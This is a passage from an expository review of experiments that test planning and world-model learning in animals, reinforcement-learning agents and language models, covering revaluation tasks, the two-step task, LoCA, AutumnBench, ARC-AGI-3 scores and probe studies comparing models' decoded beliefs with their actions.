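Williams would let a model explore an unfamiliar maze without any reward. After each move, the experimenter would steer the model's activity along one axis by the amount that the reward would have warranted: strongly upwards for the good tile, strongly downwards for the bad one and slightly downwards for the others. No text would tell the model which tiles were good. The experimenter would then stop steering and test whether the model still sought the good tile more than models that had never been steered. In a further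 round, the experimenter would swap the signals for the good and bad tiles, which should make the model seek the tile it had been avoiding. Steering in random directions would check that the effect was specific to this axis.

If the model passed, this would show that the axis is sufficient as a reward signal for learning within a conversation. To test whether the axis is also necessary, Williams suggests suppressing it while the model learns from ordinary written feedback. Neither result would establish that the model feels anything. Williams treats a shared value signal as only weak evidence of pleasant or unpleasant states, because people can track value without feeling much, as a calm chess player does.

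The proposed test is closer to incentive learning than to the salt experiment, because before the test the model experiences the new signal after each move. To resemble the salt experiment, the test would need a tile that the model had learned to avoid and a new internal state that made the tile valuable. The experimenter would then have to score the model's first move in that state, before the model had reached the tile again.

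## Changing one part of a learned task

Devaluation and the salt experiment change the value of an outcome but not the route to it. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and others compared this kind of change with a change in the route. The small maze with boxes A and B is modelled on their picture experiment.

### Relearning only the later steps

Each of 58 people played 20 short games with three phases:

1. **Learning.** They watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward.
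2. **Relearning.** They saw the sequences again, but starting from the second picture. In eight games the two rewards had changed places (reward revaluation). In another eight, each second picture now led to the other sequence's ending (transition revaluation). In the remaining four, nothing had changed.
3. **Test.** They indicated on a scale which of the two first pictures they preferred.

Subjects did not see the first pictures during relearning. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the same design. Both changes reverse which first picture is better, so a subject who understands either change should reverse their preference.

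People shifted towards the better picture after both changes, and hardly at all when nothing had changed. But they shifted less after transition revaluation than after reward revaluation, and took longer to answer.

None of the three learners fits this result on its own. As in the small maze, a model-free learner would fail both tests, a successor learner would fail only transition revaluation, and a model-based learner would pass both. A mixture of the successor and model-based learners fitted the result well. A successor learner that replays remembered steps could also produce it.

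Alternatively, people may plan but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. The second experiment tested this with 88 people, who moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing a door at each of two stages, and made a single test choice from the first room. The experimenters added policy revaluation, in which a large new reward appeared in a room that people previously had little reason to enter. No links change, so a planner that is slow only at learning links should do as well as after reward revaluation.

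The odds that people switched to the better first door were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. Results after transition and policy revaluation did not differ significantly. A learner that relied partly on a successor representation would show this pattern. Researchers still consider another explanation, a planner that learns links more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which reports a similar task with 130 people, includes simulations of a planner that learns rewards three times as fast as links.

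### A test of planning on every trial

A revaluation experiment gives only one informative choice after each change. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and others published the two-step task, which gives one on almost every trial. A person first chooses A or B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but on 30% of trials each leads to the other state. In either state, the person then chooses between two more options, each of which may pay money. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains that each option's chance of paying drifts between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning.

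The rare transitions reveal how a subject learns. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in b and wins. A model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner credits state b, which it can reach more reliably by choosing B. If it valued both states at 0.5 before the win and now values b at 0.6, then

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

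It should therefore switch to B. Researchers measure how often subjects repeat their first choice after each combination of transition (common or rare) and result (reward or none). People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. A successor learner would behave much like a planner here, because only the rewards change.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the task to GPT-3, then among the most capable language models. GPT-3 chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, then traded with one of two aliens for treasure or junk. In 200 runs of 20 trials each, it became less likely to repeat its first choice after finding treasure through a rare transition, and more likely to repeat it after finding junk through one. They concluded that GPT-3 was using a model-based approach, but warned that its behaviour might change if they worded the task differently,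 and that standard psychology tasks might be too easy.

GPT-3 could have produced both results without learning where the spaceships went. Its options were named after the planets, so it only had to choose the planet where it had just found treasure, or the other planet if it had found junk. The results are also a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable.

### Habits that look like planning

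Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already simulated an agent that follows this kind of rule. The agent uses the last result as a cue for its next choice. With practice, it learns to choose A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. It never predicts where A or B will lead, but when A leads to b by a rare transition and the agent is rewarded, it switches to B, as a planner would.

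Akam and colleagues thought it plausible that well-trained animals could learn this habit, since animals readily learn to respond to cues. Looking at earlier trials can expose the habit, because this agent's choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's also depends on the trials before it. A second agent is harder to detect. It uses all its past results to estimate which state currently gives more reward, and it has a fixed response to each answer. Its choices looked like a planner's even when the analysis covered several past trials. The researchers could still tell the two apart by fitting a complete model of each agent to the choices.

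The original task also gives subjects little reason to plan. In the simulations, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8%, while choosing at random won on 50%. Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler version with more reliable transitions, a single option in each state, and chances of reward that alternated between 80% and 20%. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

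However, the usual analysis now made even the ordinary model-free agent look like a planner. When this agent strongly preferred one option, that option was usually the right one. Right choices led more often to a reward after a common transition, or to no reward after a rare one. The agent tended to repeat its choice after these trials because it already preferred that option, but the analysis attributed the repetition to the transition and reward it had just experienced. This false sign of planning disappeared when the researchers also accounted for whether each choice had been correct.

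That correction does not deal with the habits based on cues, but a version of the task described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* does. It occasionally swaps the states that A and B usually lead to. When A usually leads to b, a subject that still chooses A after a reward in a will usually end up in the wrong state. The two-step task is still in use, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses human data from it to study planning.

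### Local Change Adaptation

Researchers usually compare model-based reinforcement learning agents by how much experience they need to master one task. An agent can do well on this measure because it explores better or has learned a better representation of what it sees, even if it plans badly. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) to measure model-based behaviour more directly.

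The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. An agent that comes close to T1 cannot leave the area around it except by finishing there. The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A, in which T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. It learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
2. The task changes to B, in which T1 pays only 1 and T2 still pays 2. The agent always starts close to T1, so it sees the new reward there but nothing of the rest of the environment.
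3. The agent continues training on task B but can now start elsewhere and explore the whole environment. The experimenters regularly pause its learning, start it roughly halfway between the end points, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

An ideal planner would go to T2 at the first evaluation, although it has not been halfway between the end points since T1 lost its value. LoCA regret measures how far an agent falls short of this:

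LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ)·Δ.

Here fᵢ is the fraction of attempts that reach T2 at evaluation i, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose an agent is evaluated every 1,000 steps, and fᵢ is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 at the first three evaluations and 1 after that. Its regret is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) × 1,000 = 1,300. An agent that always reaches T2 has a regret of 0.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the measure on simple agents in a small grid. The table gives regrets in thousands of steps. Ordinary regret is the same measure for an agent that starts on task B without the first two phases.

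| Agent | Ordinary regret | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free (an algorithm called Sarsa) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Planner slowed by irrelevant features | 33.0 | 0 |
| Agent with a model that predicts 1 step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Agent with a model that predicts 2 steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Agent with a model that predicts 5 steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The first two agents do about equally well in ordinary training, and only LoCA shows that one of them plans. Among the other three, predicting further ahead improves results in ordinary training but worsens them on LoCA. A five-step prediction depends on how the agent acts during those steps, and the five-step agent learned its predictions while heading for T1. It therefore expects to turn back towards T1 even after a first step towards T2.

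A pure successor learner should have the same problem, because it always went from the middle of the environment to T1 under task A. So although LoCA changes only a reward, it is closer to policy revaluation than to the reward swap in the picture experiment.

The researchers then tested MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and had achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari video games, on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was coming almost to rest at the bottom. MuZero's LoCA regret ranged from about 2,200 to 6,100 steps, depending on its settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero was clearly not an ideal planner, even on this simple task. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, never mastered the task, so it received no score.

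### From regret to a simpler test

Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that only a regret of 0 has a clear meaning. In the third phase, the agent can explore everywhere again, so even a model-free agent will eventually find T2. An agent may have a low regret because it relearns quickly, even if the new information about T1 never affected its choices elsewhere. MuZero's lower regret is therefore weak evidence that it was closer to planning than Sarsa. The score also depended on the starting area and the time limit. In an environment with some randomness, even a perfect agent would sometimes finish in the wrong place.

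Wan and colleagues replaced the regret with a yes-or-no test. During the second phase, while the agent is still training only near T1, they evaluate it from starting points across the whole environment and compare its average reward with the best possible. They call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best in both of the first two phases, and non-adaptive if it does so only in the first. If it fails in the first phase, they make no judgement, because an agent that never mastered task A has not shown that it knows the environment.

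Wan and colleagues tried the new test on three simple agents that learned a model of a grid and did about equally well in the first phase. The agent that passed used its model to update the values of randomly chosen locations. A second agent, otherwise identical, failed because it updated only the value of its current location, so while it was stuck near T1 the values elsewhere stayed the same. Wan and colleagues think MuZero failed partly for a similar reason. The third agent failed because its predictions two steps ahead depended on its old behaviour.

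Model-free Sarsa earned more in the second phase than either of the two agents that failed, because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A higher reward after the change therefore does not prove that an agent has adapted better, so each agent's reward has to be compared with the best possible reward.

### Old data and forgotten data

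PlaNet and DreamerV2, which use neural networks to learn a model from images, also failed. Wan and colleagues tested them on controlling a two-part arm that had to reach one of two targets. Both agents store past experiences in a replay buffer and train their models on samples from it. A large buffer still contains many experiences in which T1 gave a reward of 4, and these interfere with learning that the reward is now 1. But if the buffer is small, or the experimenters empty it when the task changes, it soon contains only experiences near T1. The network then loses what it had learned about everywhere else, including T2.

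A simpler agent, adaptive linear Dyna, avoided this dilemma. It represented each state by a few features that few other states shared, so learning about T1 barely changed its predictions elsewhere. It adapted quickly on Mountain Car, but a neural-network version failed with every buffer size and sampling method the researchers tried.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, proposed forgetting old data only in the area where new data arrive. An ordinary full buffer deletes its oldest experience, wherever that took place, whereas theirs deletes the oldest experience from the neighbourhood of the new one. To define neighbourhoods, the agent first moves at random and trains a network to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other.

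With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all came close to the best possible reward in the second phase. DreamerV2's reward predictions show why the buffer helped.

| DreamerV2's buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (actually 1) | What it remembers of T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary | about 2.5 | still remembers its reward |
| Small, ordinary | about 1 | has forgotten its reward |
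| Local forgetting | about 1 | still remembers its reward |

T2 gives a reward of 2, so an agent that expects 2.5 at T1 has good reason to keep going to T1. Its choice follows from its model, even though the model is wrong.

The local-forgetting buffer was also much smaller. On Mountain Car it held about 30,000 experiences at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. In a small grid, agents with very large ordinary buffers briefly came close to the best possible reward, when they had enough new data about T1 and had not yet lost their old data about T2. Evaluating them only at that point would have made them look adaptive, but they then got worse.

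These tasks changed only the rewards, were easy to explore and did not require planning very far ahead. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made LoCA harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one version, making the area around T1 slippery in the second phase. They gave the agent separate models for different parts of the environment. When it detects an unexpected reward in one part, it clears the old data for that part and updates only that part's model. They report that this let neural-network Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer adapt. However, the agent divides the environment by grouping states with similar rewards. This suits LoCA, where T1 and T2 give different rewards, but may work less well where distant places give the same reward.

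The failures of 2020 and 2022 were therefore failures of particular versions of these agents, and later work showed that PlaNet and DreamerV2 could pass after changes to how they store and use experience. The 2024 results appear to be the latest published LoCA scores, so there is little evidence about how current agents would score. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains why the Dreamer design should in principle suit this kind of problem. Dreamer trains its policy entirely on journeys simulated by its model, so it could revise its choices in distant places without returning to them. But this works only if the model covers those places, and an agent that explores too little may model little beyond its best route.

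### Local news and distant choices

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as a tool for analysing an agent's ability to use something learned in one place to change its choices in places it has not visited recently. They do not describe it as a benchmark of overall performance. LoCA does not measure how well an agent explores, and an agent could pass it and still handle other kinds of change badly.

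They also argue that an agent cannot pass without an internal model of the world. That is reasonable if "model" includes a store of past experiences, such as the replay buffer, which Alver and colleagues count as a kind of model. But LoCA does not measure how an agent uses what it has stored. PlaNet, Dreamer and Dyna-Q can all pass, although PlaNet searches for a good plan when it has to act, while Dreamer and Dyna-Q use their models beforehand to update a policy or stored values.

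An agent can also pass without adapting quickly. Wan and colleagues let it train near T1 for as long as it needs, and it passes if its choices elsewhere eventually become nearly optimal. Seward's rats, by contrast, needed only a single feeding.

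## Exploring without a goal, then being tested

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose WorldTest, a test that begins with unrewarded exploration, as the latent learning experiments with rats in mazes did. Agents in a LoCA experiment, by contrast, work for a reward from the start. The researchers used WorldTest to build a benchmark called AutumnBench.

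The researchers wanted to measure whether an agent has learned how an environment works, not just how to do well at one task in it. Their example is a person who often cooks in the same kitchen and so can predict when the food in a covered pot will be ready, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan a meal of several dishes.

### The six steps of WorldTest

1. The experimenters tell the agent what type of test is coming: what it will see, which actions it will have and how they will score it. They do not reveal the particular question.
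2. The agent explores the base environment without reward. It can reset the environment whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The experimenters turn the base environment into a test environment.
4. The agent uses what it has learned to form a policy for the test.
5. The agent acts in the test environment for a set number of steps.
6. The experimenters score its behaviour.

Warrier and colleagues write the third step as

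τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H).

Here M is the base environment, τ is the type of test, and ξ is the detail the agent does not know in advance, such as which goal it must reach. The result is a test environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. R depends only on behaviour, so people and models can take the same test however they represent their knowledge.

### Three tests in a small world

AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds with three tests for each, or 129 tests in all. The agent can press an arrow key, click on a cell or do nothing for a step. In 17 of the worlds, the same action can have different results.

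One of the researchers' example worlds is a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe, a blue bar roughly shows the distance to the nearest treasure, and clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it. The agent has to discover all of this for itself. The three types of test could work as follows (the details are invented).

- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid towards the end. It chooses which of six pictures fits the covered part of the last frame. If the mask covers the probe, the agent must work out where the recorded key presses have taken it.
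- **Change detection.** The agent plays in a world that behaves normally until one rule changes, so that, for instance, the up key starts moving the probe down. It must pick out the first frame that broke the old rules.
- **Planning.** The agent sees a target pattern for part of the grid, such as the probe in a certain corner, and has to produce it. It can no longer reset the world.

The agent scores 1 or 0 on the first and last of these. In change detection, it scores 1 for naming the right frame or the one before it, 0 for any earlier frame, and partial credit for any later frame.

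### Scores for people and models

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They gave five models one attempt each, and later added Claude Opus 4.6. People scored 90.2% overall. The five original models scored between 15.7% and 27.5%, and Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%. The table gives the models' scores in percent.

| | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
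|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Acting at random | at least 16 | 17 | 40 |

In the last row, an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the planning goal 40% of the time, more often than any of the original five models. The models probably took far fewer steps, so they were not necessarily worse than chance. But an agent can evidently pass many of the planning tests by luck, so some of these scores mean little.

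The random agent also triggered the changed rule 80% of the time. Under the scoring formula, even a very late answer earns about 0.2. An agent that pressed keys at random for 1,000 steps and then named the last frame would therefore average at least 16% on change detection. Three of the six models scored below 16%.

The human score of 90.2% describes the more successful participants. Many people make little effort in online studies, so the researchers used the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem. On a problem marked 1 or 0, five successes out of 20 are enough for a full human score. The gap between the models and an average participant is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

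An agent can score low even when it knows the rules. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world and used them to simulate what would happen. It still did worse than people on all three types of test. In planning, for example, it searched at most ten moves ahead.

### Resets and waiting

Warrier and colleagues think models did badly partly because they explored badly. People reset every world at least once, and afterwards they tended to repeat nearly the same moves, perhaps to see what one small change would do. On a scale where 1 means an exact repeat, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

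However, resets do not explain the differences among the models. Claude 4 Sonnet had the second-highest score of the original five, and o3, which repeated itself least after a reset, had the highest. The researchers acknowledge that they would need another experiment to show that resets help.

A more direct measure is the share of a world's rules that an agent triggered. People triggered 92.5% of them, and the models between 69% and 83%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. Exploration therefore probably matters, but a model can also trigger a rule and misunderstand it.

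In one world, for example, a blue cell moved by itself, partly at random. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw the cell move, and concluded in its notes that the left key moved it right and the other three moved it left. The notes do not mention waiting to see what happened. In the test recording, the cell moved without anyone pressing a key.

A person would probably not have made this mistake, because the human version ran in real time, so anyone who paused for a moment would have seen the cell move. The models' version stood still until they chose an action, and waiting was just one of the actions available. Things visibly move on their own in 25 of the 43 worlds, so this difference may account for some of the gap.

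### Knowing what the test will be

WorldTest differs from latent learning mainly in its first step. The experimenters told the models that their goal was to understand the rules and described the type of test that would follow, so the models, unlike Blodgett's rats, had a use from the start for what they learned. A model told to expect a planning test could concentrate on the controls, and one told to expect change detection could check each rule several times.

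This step has a practical purpose, since an agent has to know how to give its answers. But the experimenters could describe all three types of test beforehand and choose one only after the agent had finished exploring. Lampinen and colleagues did not warn their maze agents which objects would later become goals.

AutumnBench also has no control group of models that took the tests without exploring first, so we do not know how much the exploration helped. In the planning and change detection tests, an agent can keep learning the rules during the test. The models could also see the full record of their exploration while being tested, so the scores measure in-context knowledge.

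### Unsupervised reinforcement learning

An older family of benchmarks also has an unrewarded phase. In *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), agents practise without external reward, then get a task with one. During practice, they learn from intrinsic rewards, which they generate themselves, for example by counting how often they have visited a state. The benchmark has twelve tasks in controlling simulated bodies. The eight methods tested made progress on it but did not solve it.

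Warrier and colleagues object that both phases use the same environment, so the test cannot show whether an agent would notice a changed rule. This limitation does not make the older benchmark less like latent learning, because the rats also explored and ran for food in the same maze. The benchmark's agents do not know during practice what task will follow. AutumnBench's own planning test uses the original world too, without the reset.

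The bigger difference from the best rat experiments is when researchers score the agent. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) explains that they do this after a fixed amount of further training with the external reward, not when the reward first appears.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or click on a cell. The foundation tells models only that they are playing a game and should win, so the models must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels require what the player learned on earlier ones.

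The games have no separate exploration phase, so they test learning by exploration but not latent learning. Every action counts towards the score, including those that a player spends finding out how the game works. On each completed level,

score = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a fairly typical successful person took. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model scores 25%. If it needed 100, it scores 1%.

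This penalises brute force, which can work well in such games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that records the states it has reached and explores them systematically. The program did far better on early preview games than the leading language models, which scored 0%.

The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it the first time they played it. But in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

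### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows what happened next on private games, in percent.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, and the 100% comes from ARC Prize's results table. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3%.

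The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the history when it gets long. In July, OpenAI had found that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and eventually its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

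Some of the early failures therefore happened because the model did not retain what it had worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above the 62.7% it reached with maximum effort in the standard one. The article also warns against comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because they come from different setups. But the models also improved a great deal, since the score on the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

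GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand and used them to plan. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this impressive but said nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. One reason for doubt is that developers can train models on many similar games. The foundation believes this kind of practice, deliberate or not, raised scores on its two earlier benchmarks. The private games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but practice on similar games may reduce the exploration it needs to understand a new one.

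Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

The gap between people and the best models on ARC-AGI-3 thus lasted less than six months. AutumnBench's latest published score appears to be 39.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Models at the end of 2026 would probably do much better on AutumnBench, so the gap between people and Opus 4.6 is a poor guide to how those models would compare with people. Change detection may be an exception, since Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than o3 on it despite scoring far higher on planning.

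## Comparing what a model represents with what it does

Tolman had to infer what a rat knew from where it went. If a language model's weights are public, researchers can also read its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, and compare them with its choices. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as an agent's position, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact. Researchers can therefore use probes to look for competence that doesn't show in the model's behavior.

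### A grid with a key and a door

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. Before each move, it received the whole grid as text and a note on whether it held the key, but no record of earlier moves. It then reasoned in writing and chose a direction. The experiment had no exposure phase, so it tested whether the model used information it had just read.

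The researchers collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move without reasoning. Probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door. Together, these estimates gave a probability q(s) for each possible state s.

The researchers estimated the model's goals with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that best explain a set of choices. They gave each state a value g(s) and adjusted these values until moves to higher-valued states matched the moves the model tended to make.

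### The belief-action gap

The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value between the best available move and the move the model made, given its decoded beliefs and inferred values. If T(s,a) is the state that move a leads to from s, then

expected value of a = Σ q(s)·g(T(s,a)), summed over all states s

gap = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the move made.

Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is on square X and a 20% chance that it is on Y. Moving up leads to a state worth 5 from X and 1 from Y. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from X and 4 from Y. Then

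up: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

right: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4.

If the model moves right, the gap is 1.8. An agent that knew its square could expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, so knowing the square would be worth another 0.6. Adding this to the gap gives a total regret of 2.4.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
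| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap shrank after reasoning, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probes identified the agent's exact square in 34.8% of held-out states before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues concluded that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its representation of the grid more precise.

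However, the gap can also shrink just because the beliefs become vaguer. If the probe in the example had given X and Y equal chances, both moves would have been worth 3, and moving right would have left no gap. Total regret is less vulnerable to this because it compares the moves within each state before averaging. It fell by only half as much as the gap, and in the states that were new to the probes it hardly fell, from 0.700 to 0.670. Reasoning probably improved consistency, but by less than one would infer from the gap.

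The inferred values are also uncertain. In new states, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four directions would predict 25%. A move may therefore look inconsistent only because the inferred values are wrong. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two sets may not be on the same scale.

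### Changing the text and changing the activations

To find when the model settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. At some of these points, they also asked it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. The chosen move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did any of the six answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

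In three cases, the agent tried to walk into a wall even though the model's answers identified the wall. These cases clearly show a model not using a fact it can state, but the researchers picked them from a set of failures. Other bad moves are harder to interpret, because a model can be right about the neighbouring squares and still misjudge the route.

The researchers next added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model almost always switched if it was still undecided, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when it had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice 9.6% of the time.

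Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers changed them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could measure how settled the model's decision was. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at these tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

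A probe can therefore read information from activations even when changing them hardly affects the choice. In the mosaic experiments with family trees, by contrast, models' answers changed in the predicted way. Okcu and colleagues caution that they tried only certain layers and kinds of edit, so the information they decoded may still have influenced the choice.

### Wrong beliefs or unused ones

An earlier experiment with the same model points more towards wrong beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, since one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map. Still, an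 imprecise map could account for many of the errors.

The agent also picked up a key in 17% of runs with no door to open. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this behaviour would be more like a habit than a mistake about the grid.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) stated the payoffs, so they did not have to infer values. Three language models repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. A probe estimated those probabilities from the models' activations. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best action given the probe's estimate.

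This is good evidence that the models played badly, but the probe may have worked out part of the opponent's strategy itself, since a simple predictor given only the record of the game estimated that strategy almost as well. The result is more convincing for the models' own stated estimates, because acting on those would also have earned more than the models' actual play. But the models had to answer with a single letter, and reasoning first might have helped them use these estimates.

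### Searching after the search has failed

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a similar gap in agents that use a search tool. The agents had eight actions to find two facts and answer a question. Sometimes the tool failed and returned a paragraph from another question's documents. It might fail throughout, recover after one to three results, or break down partway, so giving up immediately was not always best.

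After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The question did not appear in the original conversation, so it could not affect what the agent did next. The seven agents were four Qwen and Llama models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, which was trained to search with reinforcement learning. They labeled a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching.

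Qwen3-8B rated five results in a row useless on 292 questions, and then answered only one of those questions. Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had five useless ratings in a row on 284 questions, and answered one without being forced to. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114.

The agents might not have known that their actions were limited or that leaving a question unanswered counted as a failure. When the researchers told them both facts, the smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. Given 16 actions instead of eight, they waited until the sixteenth. Showing these models a running count of useless results did not make them stop either.

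The researchers then added a rule that forced a model to answer after five useless results in a row. This raised the average success rates of five models by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception because it was somewhat more likely to stop after a longer run of failures, but it still used up its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

These agents kept searching after the search had stopped providing useful information, much like a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has stopped. They also resemble Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing the lever after they had come to dislike the food. In both cases, a separate check showed that the subject had judged the outcome correctly. But this parallel is less close, because useful information was still as valuable to the agents as before.

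Zhang and colleagues' results show that the agents rarely acted on a judgment they could make accurately. The results do not show that the agents had a habit, because the study did not compare short with long training. The agents also had some reason to keep trying a failing search tool, since it might recover.

### Facts that a model rarely states

A model can also encode a fact but almost never produce it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and counting how often the correct one ranks higher. It compares rankings based on a model's output probabilities with rankings from a probe. If the probe ranks the answers better, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

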